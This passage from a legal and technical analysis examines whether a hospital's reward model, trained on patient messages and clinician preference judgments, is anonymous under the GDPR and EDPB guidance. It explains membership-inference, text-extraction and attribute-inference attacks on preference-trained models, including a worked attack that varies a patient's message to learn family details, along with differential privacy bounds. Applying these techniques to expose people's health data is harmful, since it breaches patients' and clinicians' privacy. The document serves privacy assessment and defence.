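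**An independent research institute** decides for itself what to do with the model, so identifiability is judged from its perspective. In a similar EDPB example, a hospital permanently gives an institute excerpts from patient records that do not identify anyone by themselves. The institute can see that the model favours stopping lithium, but not that this is one person's opinion. If the hospital has published a description of its dataset that mentions a single lithium specialist, and its website lists one psychiatrist for pregnant patients, a researcher can name C-41 within minutes. If neither fact is available, the researcher can only guess. The EDPB does not count an inference when the person making it can't tell whether it is right, so the weights could well be anonymous for the institute. They would stop being anonymous if the institute hired somebody from the hospital's psychiatric ward.

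**The public** can download the weights after an open release, and that includes C-41's colleagues, who know who handles lithium. The hospital would have to show that the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone who can download them, and on these facts it can't. It also couldn't recall downloaded copies if a better re-identification technique appeared later, whereas it could withdraw weights it had kept in-house.

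It is a little odd that a company with the same file and the same knowledge would have duties under the GDPR as Hospital A's contractor but perhaps none as an independent researcher. The EDPB's concern about outsourcing explains the contractor's duties, but the file is no safer with the researcher. If the weights reveal nothing about any individual, they are anonymous for all four holders.

### Objections to a relative standard

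In the Banco Popular case, the Supervisor and the EDPB relied partly on the law's preamble, which refers to identification by the controller "or by another person" and treats pseudonymised data as information on an identifiable person. They argued that it was enough that somebody could identify the authors. The CJEU replied that "another person" means only somebody who has, or may have, access to the means of identification. It also pointed out that there would be no reason to weigh cost, time and technology if all pseudonymised data were personal data for everyone.

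Commentators still disagree about what the court decided. *When data relate to us*, from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, reads the judgment as requiring an objective assessment of what anyone could reasonably do with the data, and contrasts it with a European Commission proposal to change the definition of personal data. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law*, takes the opposite view. Chiara's reading fits the text better, since the CJEU expressly accepted that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for people other than the controller. EDRi has a point about objectivity, though, because an organisation can't make data anonymous just by declaring that it doesn't want to identify anyone.

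The EDPB worried that pseudonymised data would lose the GDPR's protection as soon as it reached an outsider, who could then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction. The CJEU answered that the data becomes personal again if it goes to a third party who may be able to identify people. This meets the objection in principle, but the outsider has to assess whether the next recipient can identify anyone. If a research institute wrongly decides that the recipient can't identify C-41, neither C-41 nor the regulator is likely to hear about it. The duty to inform helps somewhat, because Hospital A must tell C-41 that the institute may have a copy.

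Another argument for the relative standard is that an organisation can't fulfil some duties without knowing who the people are. For example, an institute that can't find C-41 can't send them a notice. This is a good reason not to require notices, but a weaker one for dropping every duty, because the institute could keep the file secure without knowing anyone's name. Article 11 of the GDPR already exempts controllers from most individual requests when they can show that they can't identify the person. The law could therefore have kept the institute within the GDPR and excused it from the duties it couldn't fulfil.

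*It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out that keeping genetic data away from a person's relatives does not stop someone from using the relatives' own genetic data to identify that person. The same can happen with ordinary text. If Marta has written publicly about losing her baby while on lithium, a researcher could match her post to her sister's message, even though Marta never receives the dataset. A relative standard can deal with this as long as the assessment covers everything the researcher can find, including information from people who will never see the data. Hospital A would have to consider Marta's online posts, though it probably knows of her only from that one message.

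## What can be recovered from a trained reward model

A researcher would need to obtain her sister's message, or reconstruct enough of it from the weights, to match it to Marta's public post. An ordinary reward model returns only scores, so it can leak information only through those scores or its weights.

### How a score can give a record away

Training pushes the model to agree with the recorded choices. It can do this by learning what good advice looks like or by memorizing individual pairs of answers. If it has memorized a pair, it tends to score the two answers further apart. Suppose Hospital A's model scores the two lithium answers 5 points apart, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 99% chance that a person prefers answer A. For a similar pair from a patient outside the dataset, the gap is 1 point and the chance is 73%. Someone who already has the message and both answers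 could take the wider gap as a sign that the pair was in the training data.

That sign is unreliable on its own because answer B is dangerous advice, and any competent medical model might score it 5 points lower. A better test compares the gap with the one from a similar model trained without the pair.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model. Eldagla and colleagues used the same preference data to compare two methods that store a vector for each rater. With an older method called LoRe, the model agreed with 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones. With their own method, which penalises large weights, the figures were 72.5% and 67%. A crude membership test would flag a pair as training data whenever the model agrees with the recorded choice. Against the LoRe model, it would catch 99.5% of the training pairs and wrongly flag 61% of the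 others. Against the second model, the two rates would be less than six points apart, making the test nearly useless. The researchers were studying personal preferences and ran no privacy test, but their figures suggest that two reward models trained on identical data can differ greatly in how much they reveal about it.

Developers know about memorisation because it hurts quality. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes reward models whose performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) finds that reward models preferentially memorise pairs with a wide margin between the two answers. If that holds for medical data, the model may retain least about the close calls, which probably reveal most about a clinician's thinking.

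Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, trained reward models on code that they had labelled good or bad. Those models scored the good examples far above the bad ones, while a reward model trained on other code scored both groups about the same. The models could have produced this gap without memorising the examples. The researchers had planted 100 invented file paths, many containing a person's name, in the good examples, and each path appeared in about 15 of them, so a model could separate the groups just by learning that such paths are good.

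No one seems to have published a membership test run directly on a separately trained reward model. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on preference data.

### Membership tests on preference data

Membership inference means using a model to determine whether a given record or person was in its training data. It differs from inferring an attribute, such as a clinician's view on lithium, and from extracting the training text itself. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places membership inference and extraction on a continuum because both exploit memorisation. The two are very different for patient P-2291, because someone testing for membership usually already has her message.

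The main membership study on preference data, first posted in 2024, comes from researchers at Amazon. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested policy models trained in two ways. Some learned from a reward model's scores through an algorithm called PPO. Others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. For each answer, the researchers divided the probability that the trained model gave it by the probability from a reference model, usually the same model before preference training. To test a whole pair, they subtracted one ratio from the other:

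test score = π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) − π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)

A high score suggests that the pair was in the training data. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the test scored 0.93 against the DPO version of the language model Mistral-7B, but only 0.52 against the PPO version. On the much easier task of writing positive film reviews, it scored 0.56 against the DPO version and 0.51 against the PPO version. Feng and colleagues think Mistral-7B could already do the easy task, so training it required little memorisation. On the same reviews, the test scored 0.77 against a DPO version of GPT-2, a small model that had more to learn. Advising pregnant patients about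 medicines is presumably closer to answering technical questions than to writing positive film reviews.

The 0.52 is easy to misread as good news about reward models. Feng and colleagues never tested the reward model, only the policy model that learned from its scores. Their result is reassuring if Hospital A shares its chatbot and keeps the reward model at home. If it shares the reward model, the DPO result may be the better guide, because a DPO model contains a reward model of its own. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, give the formula:

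r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

The last term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore minimises the same kind of penalty as ordinary reward-model training, on the same pairs. A separate reward model could still leak less, for instance if its developers train fewer weights or make fewer passes through the data. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the theory in Feng and colleagues' paper suggests that smaller datasets carry more risk, and 12,000 pairs is a small dataset.

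Somebody who has the message and both answers may also want to know which answer the clinician chose. Jiang and colleagues tested this on DPO models. A guess can be right because one answer is better, so they first subtracted the success rate of a model that had never seen the preferences. They then subtracted the improvement on new pairs, which reflects general learning. The remainder, due to memorisation, was between 7 and 10 percentage points on three public datasets after one pass through the data. This is a modest advantage for guessing one click. It might accumulate over 200 clicks by the same clinician, but the researchers did not test that.

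### Text from the underlying language model

A typical reward model's weights include most of a language model, so anyone who has them could put back the layer that predicts words and try to make the model write out patients' messages. Whether this works on a reward model also appears to be untested.

A common design freezes the language model and trains only the final scoring layer. If Hospital A uses it, the language model does not change, so training cannot leave traces of the messages there. Everything learned from the 12,000 pairs is stored in the scoring layer's few thousand numbers. If the hospital trains the whole network, traces of the messages could end up anywhere in it, although reward training does not involve predicting the patients' words.

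Pappu and colleagues measured how much training text reaches the policy model. They gave models the beginning of a training example and counted it as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly and a control model that had not trained on it did not. A model trained directly on the examples memorised 17.6% of them. When the examples were in the reward model's training data instead, the policy model reproduced 0.9%. For the invented file paths, the rate fell from 50% to zero. Models trained directly on preferences, using a method related to DPO, memorised 18% to 20% of the full examples but only 0.6% of the file paths.

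The study also covers the last training step, where Hospital A might use real patient messages as prompts. The policy model memorised fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in this step, even after 70 passes.

These figures count only near-exact copies, but a paraphrase such as "Her sister miscarried on lithium" exposes Marta as much as the original sentence does. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared generated text with training data by meaning instead of by characters, and estimated that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what can be extracted. It also found that open models readily repeat data from the reinforcement-learning stage. The study used language models trained on published datasets that included many mathematics examples, so this estimate may not apply to patient messages. Still, 0.9% probably underestimates the total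 leakage.

A generative reward model still has its word-predicting layer, so anyone could try to extract text from it without modifying it. Hospital A would have to test directly whether such extraction works.

### Working out who a rater is

Reward models that store a vector for each rater are obvious candidates for recovering personal attributes, but no published experiment seems to have inferred a rater's age, beliefs or identity from these vectors. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) comes fairly close. It studies models that predict how individual annotators will label a text, and reports that clusters of annotator vectors differ in their most common demographic features. This is a tendency among groups, a much weaker result than inferring one person's age.

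Recommender systems also store a vector for each user. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier work in which such vectors leaked users' private attributes. Its own experiments use vectors that describe items, and show that someone who identifies the items can sometimes then re-identify the users. These results are only suggestive for reward models, because what a person buys or watches may reveal more about them than their choices between two chatbot replies.

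The personal vectors that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to real data would be a poor source of personal attributes, because they barely helped to predict choices. But when the researchers planted an artificial preference in the *PRISM* data, accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to 83%. So the fairly small number of pairs per person in that dataset is enough to expose a strong and consistent preference. C-41's vector would probably reveal that clinician's view on lithium.

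Replacing codes with general descriptions of the clinicians may not protect their identities. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual annotators' judgments from their age, gender, race and education. These attributes improved predictions a lot when an annotator's combination was unique, but hardly at all when many others shared it. The models were using the unique combinations as substitutes for an identity code. Among 60 clinicians, many combinations of age, gender and specialty will be unique.

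The reasons annotators write for their labels can also reveal information about them. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) warns against using models that imitate how particular annotators explain their labels to infer private attributes, since repeated behaviour can reflect demographic, cultural or ideological patterns.

### How much a positive test proves

Membership tests have had mixed results. Feng and colleagues write that most tests barely beat guessing on the huge text collections used to pretrain language models, partly because a model is trained on each text about once. Preference datasets are far smaller, and developers may train on them several times.

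A more basic objection is that a positive result means little unless one knows how often the test flags records that were never in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues make this objection in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data*, cited in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). To measure the false alarm rate, an outsider would need a version of the model trained without the record, which is usually unavailable. The comparison records can also mislead. If Hospital A's training messages date from 2025 and the comparison messages from 2026, a test may just be detecting mentions of a newly approved drug. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) applies methods from causal inference to evaluating these tests.

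The objection applies more strongly to a patient who suspects a company used her messages than to a hospital checking its own model. Hospital A can set aside randomly chosen patients' data before training, and it can retrain a model several times on 12,000 pairs.

Even a well-measured test can produce weak evidence when few people are in the data. Suppose a test catches 10% of the patients in Hospital A's dataset and wrongly flags 1% of those outside it. Here is what happens if somebody runs it on all 200,000 patients:

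- Of the 4,000 patients in the data, the test flags 400.
- Of the 196,000 others, it flags 1,960.
- A flagged patient is therefore in the data with probability 400 / 2,360, or about 17%.

Before the test, the probability of membership was 2%. A flag makes membership more than eight times as likely, but five out of six flags are still wrong. The test also misses 3,600 of the 4,000 members. An AUROC figure such as 0.93 can't replace this calculation, because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't show how many members the test catches at a 1% false-alarm rate.

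Outside knowledge can greatly change how likely a flagged patient is to be in the dataset. If somebody knows that the messages came mostly from one clinic, where one patient in five is in the dataset, a patient from that clinic who is flagged by the same test is 71% likely to be a member. Membership would then also reveal that she attended the clinic. Whether either percentage is low enough to satisfy the law is a separate question.

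### Differential privacy

Testing can only show how well known attacks work. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's records, can change what a training process produces, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Let M be the training process, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in the protected record or person. For every possible set of outcomes E,

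P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails. Now let E be all the models for which a test flags patient P-2291. The left side becomes the chance of flagging her when she is in the data, and the right side contains the chance of flagging her when she isn't:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

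Suppose Hospital A trains with differential privacy at ε = 1 for each patient, and δ is small enough to ignore. Since e¹ is about 2.72, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can identify at most 2.7% of the patients in the data. It would correctly flag at most 109 people and wrongly flag 1,960, so a flagged patient is at most about 5% likely to be in the data.

How much a guarantee protects a patient depends on what counts as one unit. Many published methods protect a single preference pair. If a patient contributed three pairs, three guarantees of ε = 1 add up to ε = 3 for her, and e³ is about 20. The ceiling rises to 29%, above the 17% from the invented test, so the guarantee wouldn't rule out that test.

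| Protection for a patient with three pairs | Chance that a flagged patient is in the data |
|---|---|
| None, using the invented test | 17% |
| ε = 1 for the whole patient | at most 5% |
| ε = 1 for each pair | at most 29% |
| ε = 8 for the whole patient | at most 98% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks often fall well short of them. But for a clinician with 200 pairs, ε = 1 per pair adds up to ε = 200, and the formula then places no limit on an attack's success. To keep each clinician's total at ε = 1 by simple addition, the hospital would need ε = 0.005 per pair.

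Protecting C-41's privacy conflicts with the purpose of the model because C-41 is the only lithium specialist. With strong protection, the model would come out much the same with or without C-41's pairs, so it couldn't learn much about lithium from them. The hospital would do better to have several clinicians judge lithium questions. If only her sister's messages mention Marta, protecting all of her sister's records also protects Marta.

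The guarantee still holds after later processing. If the hospital trains a policy model using only a private reward model's scores, the policy model is protected too, unless the hospital also uses real patient messages as prompts. Repeated training on the same data weakens the guarantee because the ε values add up, although better accounting methods give a smaller total than plain addition. Jiang and colleagues also point out that private training does not protect information already in the starting model.

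### The cost in accuracy

The usual way to train with differential privacy is to limit how far any one record can move the weights at each step, and then add random noise. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* applies this to a reward model alone, training only the scoring layer on top of a small frozen language model, Gemma-2B, with 32,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset. The private reward model agreed with 58.9% of new choices at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Private versions of two methods that train the policy model got about 52% and 53%. Because quadrupling ε gained less than one percentage point, the paper suggests that the frozen language model limited accuracy more than the noise did. The privacy guarantee covers each pair separately.

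The paper's theory helps explain why protecting clinicians reduces quality so much more than protecting patients. Under its assumptions, the loss in the final policy's quality has a statistical part proportional to d/n and a privacy part proportional to d/(n²ε²), where n is the number of pairs and d is the number of weights in the scoring layer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the privacy part is 1/(nε²) times the statistical part. For a patient with three pairs, ε = 1/3 per pair is enough, and with 12,000 pairs in total the privacy part is less than a thousandth of the statistical part. For a clinician, ε = 0.005 per pair makes the privacy part more than three times the statistical part.

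Protecting only the click reduces accuracy less than protecting the whole record, and training is faster. The simplest method is to flip some of the recorded choices at random. At ε = 1, the hospital would keep each real choice with a probability of 73% and reverse it otherwise. Jiang and colleagues developed a more accurate technique for DPO, and at ε = 1 their model agreed with 63.6% of new choices, against 64.8% without privacy protection. When they protected the whole record, accuracy fell to 55%, against 64% without protection, even at the very loose setting of ε = 16, and training took six times as long. But hiding the click doesn't protect patient P-2291, whose secrets are in her message. It also gives little protection to a clinician with 200 pairs, because a consistent opinion can still be detected when a quarter of the choices are wrong.

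Other experiments found that protecting choices reduced performance more. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), researchers trained a reward model on altered choices and then used it to train a policy model. The policy model scored 0.607 at ε = 2 and 0.530 at ε = 0.1, against 0.704 for ordinary DPO. The training methods also differed, so privacy may not account for the whole difference.

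*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) protects all of one person's records together, which is what Hospital A's clinicians would need. The noise grows with the number of records per person. On a summarisation task at ε = 8, the trained model won 63% of comparisons with the model before feedback training. Useful learning is therefore possible at that level, but the same setting allows 98% certainty that a flagged patient at Hospital A was in the training data.

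If the hospital also uses patients' messages as prompts for the policy model, it needs to protect them at that stage too. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that training with private prompts at ε = 8 still improved a model's results on two mathematics tests, by 2.5 and 3.6 percentage points. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so a hospital that has only a noisy reward model to train against may gain less.

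## The European regulators' test for an anonymous model, applied to a reward model

Attack results matter in law because European regulators judge a trained model by how likely it is that someone can extract personal data from it. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB replied that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such a model does not always fall outside the definition, so authorities have to assess each model separately. Training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may still be able to recover it even though its mathematical form looks nothing like the original.

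### Opinion 28/2024 step by step

An authority that follows the Opinion works through five questions:

1. Did the developer train the model on personal data? The Opinion covers only such models, and Hospital A's is one.
2. Did the developer design the model to provide personal data about people in the training set? If so, the model is not anonymous and the analysis stops. The EDPB's examples are a generative model tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice, and a model meant to reply with training data when a user asks about a specific person.
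3. How likely is it that someone could extract personal data about those people directly from the weights?
4. How likely is it that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident?
5. Can the controller document its answers?

For the model to be anonymous, the likelihoods in questions 3 and 4 must both be insignificant for every person whose data went into training, given the means reasonably likely to be used. Reducing one doesn't compensate for the other. For example, if Hospital A filters names out of a model's output, queries become safer, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filter.

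The EDPB lists safeguards that authorities should look for, including removing irrelevant personal data before training, regularisation (for example, penalising large weights so that the model learns general patterns rather than single records) and differential privacy. The presence or absence of any one safeguard does not determine whether a model is anonymous.

An authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one. It may accept less testing for the internal model because only employees can reach it, while an unknown number of people can attack a public model by unknown methods. Keeping the model in-house may not help Hospital A much, though, because the people who know that C-41 judged the lithium questions are its own staff.

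A hosted model, which outsiders can query but not download, falls in between. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues at the Swedish institute RISE point out that the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines don't specify whether to assess such a model's weights or its outputs. The researchers also note that the best-established membership attacks need only the outputs. Limiting queries per account helps, but attackers can open more accounts. One AI provider reported that people trying to copy its models had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

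### The three criteria

The Opinion tells authorities to use the most recent European guidance on anonymisation. In 2024, that was a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor. The draft Guidelines 02/2026 update that opinion and set out three criteria. Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails any of them needs further analysis and may still be anonymous.

**No Record Isolation** means that the data contains no unique combination of attributes relating to a single person. A "record" is everything in the data known to relate to one person, even if it takes up several rows. Patient P-2291's messages therefore form one record in Hospital A's feedback dataset, and that record is almost certainly unique. But a record can be unique without allowing anyone to identify the person, as *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) points out.

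**No Linkage** means that nobody can match a record to one in another dataset that relates "with certainty or high likelihood" to the same person, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*. The EDPB thinks opinion survey answers without demographic details are likely to meet this criterion, because nobody has recorded the same information elsewhere.

**No Inference** means nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person. This criterion matters most for AI models, which usually contain no separate records to isolate or link. According to the EDPB, someone can query a model with what they already know about a person to learn something new. If what they learn is specific and meaningful, the model fails the criterion.

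An organisation can apply the criteria from the perspective of each likely holder, which the EDPB calls the contextual approach. Or it can use a simplified approach and assume that somebody will use any technique that is reasonably likely to be available to anyone. The simplified approach is safer for an organisation that wants to be sure its data is anonymous. Outsiders can't use it to prove that data is not anonymous, so C-41 could not win a complaint against Hospital A just by showing that the weights fail the simplified approach.

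### With and without one person's records

Paragraph 71 of the draft gives three ways to check whether an inference about a person relies on the data under examination. The best is to trace how someone drew the inference, but this is rarely possible in a network with billions of weights. The next best is to compare models trained with and without the person's records. If the original data no longer exists, an organisation can show that someone could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge, which creates a rebuttable presumption.

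A footnote expresses the comparison mathematically. Let D be the original dataset and D′ the same dataset without any data about one person. Let A be the process that produces the output, here training, so that A(D) and A(D′) are two reward models. Let S be something an observer wants to know, such as whether C-41 thinks pregnant patients should stop lithium. The model relates to C-41 if the observer can infer S from A(D) but not from A(D′).

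A second footnote describes the result as a change in belief. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that C-41 favours or opposes stopping. After scoring some lithium answers with A(D), the manager is 95% sure that C-41 favours it. Putting the same questions to A(D′) leaves the manager at 50%. The EDPB looks for a "significantly different" belief, one "on which an action could turn". A move from 50% to 95% would surely qualify, and a move to 52% presumably wouldn't. The 2014 opinion accepted that some merely probabilistic inferences do not break anonymity, and *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) finds support there for measuring an inference against a baseline.

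Differential privacy starts from the same two datasets. Brännvall and colleagues read it as a limit on how much any inference can differ between A(D) and A(D′), while a membership test tries to tell the two apart. That makes it possible to translate ε into the EDPB's language of belief. Suppose Hospital A trains with a guarantee of ε for each clinician's complete records, δ is small enough to ignore, and C-41's view doesn't affect anyone else's choices. Replacing C-41's pairs with pairs expressing the opposite view amounts to one removal and one addition, and each can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. So for any model the training might produce,

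P(model | C-41 favours stopping) ≤ e^(2ε) × P(model | C-41 opposes stopping)

If a manager starts at 50%, the odds can rise from 1 to 1 to at most e^(2ε) to 1. That limit is 7.4 to 1, or 88%, at ε = 1, and 1.22 to 1, or 55%, at ε = 0.1. The 88% is only an upper limit, but a manager could easily act on a probability that high. So ε = 1 might not satisfy the EDPB on its own, even though many engineers would call it strong protection.

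The EDPB's comparison covers only the inferences that the hospital thought of testing, while differential privacy covers all of them. Differential privacy also protects C-17's taste for short answers as strongly as C-41's view on lithium, although only the view on lithium is likely to affect anyone's rights and interests. A model can therefore meet the No Inference criterion without a useful differential privacy guarantee.

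The EDPB's dataset D′ also leaves out all data relating to the person, including what others wrote about them, so a guarantee for single preference pairs doesn't match it. Under the 2024 Opinion, authorities should check for privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, but the 2026 draft doesn't mention differential privacy. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for its privacy parameter, ε.

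Removing one person at a time can also miss what the model reveals about a small group. Suppose two specialists, C-41 and C-42, judged all the lithium questions and both favour stopping. If Hospital A removes either one's pairs, the model still favours stopping because of the other's. The comparison suggests that the model relies on neither, yet a colleague who knows that these two did all the judging can work out what both of them think. The EDPB's footnote assumes that D′ represents the population at large, which the EDPB defines as a large group, and one remaining specialist is not a large group. Hospital A should therefore also try removing small teams together.

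### The pooled model, for a patient and a clinician

No authority or court appears to have ruled on a reward model, so any conclusion about Hospital A comes from applying general tests, one of which is still a draft.

The hospital didn't design the pooled model to provide data about anyone in the training set, and the model contains no row for patient P-2291 that somebody could isolate or link. So the result of the test for her depends on what someone could infer about her from the model.

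Someone who already has a patient's message and both answers could test whether the pair was in the training data. The EDPB accepts that a person's presence in a dataset can itself reveal something about them. In its example, finding Alex in a dataset about a rowing club shows that he belongs to the club. At Hospital A, finding the pair would reveal that the patient wrote to the chatbot, which anyone holding her message probably knows already. It would reveal more if the hospital had taken the messages from a single psychiatric clinic.

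To count, a technique must also produce results reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. In one EDPB example, someone infers salaries from a company dataset but gets only one employee's right and can't tell whose, which isn't enough. The EDPB gives no percentage, but by the same reasoning, a membership flag that is wrong five times out of six probably isn't enough either. A flag that is right 71% of the time, as with patients from one heavily represented clinic, is harder to dismiss.

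A more worrying attack starts with partial knowledge. Suppose a neighbour knows that P-2291 is pregnant and takes lithium, and wants to learn about her family. The neighbour writes several versions of P-2291's message, in which her sister lost a baby, had a healthy baby or isn't mentioned, and checks which version produces the widest gap between the model's scores for a good answer and a bad one. If the model has memorised P-2291's pair, the true version might produce the widest gap. It might also do so for ordinary medical reasons, since a family history of miscarriage can change what counts as good advice. To distinguish these explanations, Hospital A has to try the same versions on models trained without her pairs.

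If the hospital trained only a small scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, this attack would probably fail for nearly all patients. If it trained the whole network and went through the data several times, it would have to test the model to find out whether the attack works.

Clinician C-17 judged 200 pairs on many different topics. The pooled model doesn't accept a clinician code, so nobody can query it for C-17's preferences. Its scores mostly reflect the whole panel and would barely change without C-17's pairs. The model is therefore very likely anonymous with respect to C-17.

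The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining personal data from a model to be insignificant for every person. If clinician C-41 judged all the lithium questions, the likelihood isn't insignificant for C-41, because the scores reveal C-41's view to anyone who knows who judged those questions. That is enough to make the whole file personal data for Hospital A and for anyone else who can identify C-41, even if the other 59 clinicians and all 4,000 patients are safe. The remedy is to retrain with several psychiatrists' judgments on lithium.

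The language model on which a reward model is built may also repeat personal data from its own training. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) argues that a model fine-tuned on health data can't meet the Opinion's standard if its foundation model may do this. The argument is weaker for a reward model that returns only a number, but someone with the weights could try to restore the missing word-predicting layer. So Hospital A might show that its own patients and clinicians are safe and still be unable to call the entire file anonymous. National authorities disagree about whether a language model's weights contain personal data.

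### A model with a vector for each rater

A model that stores eight numbers under each clinician's code may fail the test at an earlier step. Under paragraph 29 of the Opinion, a model is not anonymous if its developer specifically designed it to provide personal data about people in the training set, or to make such data available in some way. Given the code C-17 and an answer, this model predicts how much C-17 would like the answer.

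The EDPB's first example is a voice model, which produces sentences that the speaker never said. It would therefore help Hospital A little to object that the prediction is new, since C-17 never saw that answer, and that the model isn't reproducing training data. It also doesn't help much that these vectors may predict poorly, because the EDPB recognises that personal data taken from a model can be inaccurate, and paragraph 29 depends on what the developer designed the model to do.

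A better objection is that Hospital A may store the vectors only to keep one clinician's unusual tastes from distorting the shared part of the model, without ever looking up what C-17 prefers. In that case, it is doubtful that the hospital "specifically designed" the model to provide data about its clinicians. If the hospital uses the vectors to predict what particular clinicians would choose, paragraph 29 seems to apply. It would apply more clearly if the model also gave each clinician a capability score.

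For Hospital A itself, the answer makes little difference, because the model fails the ordinary test as well:

- **Isolation:** eight decimal numbers fitted to one clinician's choices are almost certainly unique among 60 people.
- **Linkage:** if C-17 later rates answers at Hospital B under another code, someone with both models could try to match the vectors, provided that both models use the same directions. This would work best for clinicians with strong and consistent tastes.
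- **Inference:** tracing is easy here. The numbers under C-17's code come from C-17's choices, and without those choices there would be no vector.

The vectors are personal data for the hospital because it has the code file. They could be anonymous for an independent institute that lacks the file and can't identify any of the clinicians, however the hospital designed the model. The Opinion predates the Banco Popular judgment, and paragraph 29 assumes that the information relates to an identified or identifiable person.

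A simpler solution is to replace the 60 vectors with their average before sharing the model. On the real datasets tested so far, removing the personal part of the vectors barely reduced accuracy. The resulting model is close to a pooled model and has to pass the same test, including for C-41.

If patients rate the answers to their own questions, the vectors correspond to patients instead. A patient's vector might show that she prefers answers that avoid psychiatric medicines.

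### A model that writes out its reasons

A generative reward model is meant to justify a choice between two answers, so writing text doesn't by itself bring it under paragraph 29. The risk falls under question 4, because the Opinion also covers personal data obtained by accident. For example, a clinician at Hospital B might ask the model to compare two answers about lithium and read in the explanation that a patient's sister lost her baby while taking the drug.

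That sentence might be general medical caution, or it might come from P-2291's message. Hospital A can generate explanations for many lithium questions that don't mention a sister, count how often the explanations mention one, and do the same with models trained without P-2291's pairs. It should look for paraphrases as well as exact copies. If it trained the model on clinicians' written explanations, it should also check whether the output imitates one clinician's phrasing closely enough for colleagues to recognise the clinician.

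If none of 10,000 independently generated explanations mentions the sister, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate for those prompts is below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 300 disclosures in a million explanations. People outside the hospital may also use prompts designed to draw out this kind of detail.

A filter on the output could make this model acceptable as a hosted service, but it would not restrict someone who receives the weights. This model seems harder to show to be anonymous than the other designs considered here, especially for an open release. Hospital A could remove family details from the messages and explanations before training, or share only a model that returns scores.

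### What Hospital A needs on file

If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the hospital took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty and go on to examine the hospital's other obligations. A missing file doesn't turn anonymous weights into personal data, but it leaves the hospital unable to defend its claim. Drawing on the Opinion's list and the recommendations of Brännvall and colleagues, Hospital A should keep:

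- its data protection impact assessment, or its reasons for not doing one, and any advice from its data protection officer;
- a description of each data source, including the starting model, and of what the hospital removed before training;
- the training method, including which weights it trained, how often it went through the data, and any privacy guarantee with its ε, its δ and the unit it protects;
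- a list of the people who might obtain or query the model, what they already know, and which attacks they could run;
- the test reports, showing who tested what, when and how, with the uncertainty of the results and separate figures for the most exposed patients and clinicians;
- the comparisons between models trained with and without particular people;
- what it told Hospitals B and C about the remaining risks, and which events should trigger a new assessment.

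The EDPB also suggests recording the ratio of training data to weights. If Hospital A trains only a scoring layer of 4,096 weights, it has about three preference pairs per weight. Training a whole network of 8 billion weights on the same data would mean more than 600,000 weights per pair, which gives the model much more room to memorise.

Test reports need careful reading because the law protects each individual, while most tests measure averages. Suppose a membership test wrongly flags one patient in a thousand. Among Hospital A's 4,000 patients, it would flag about four by chance even if the model leaked nothing. Seven flags wouldn't be remarkable, so three patients whose data had leaked could go unnoticed. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to validate their methods on cases where they know the answer. The hospital could add invented patients to a trial version of the dataset,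 train a model on it, and count how many the test finds.

The hospital should do all this before deleting the 12,000 pairs. Once they are gone, nobody can train a model that leaves out P-2291's records, and the hospital can rely only on the weaker presumption if she later complains.

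## The dispute over whether model weights contain personal data

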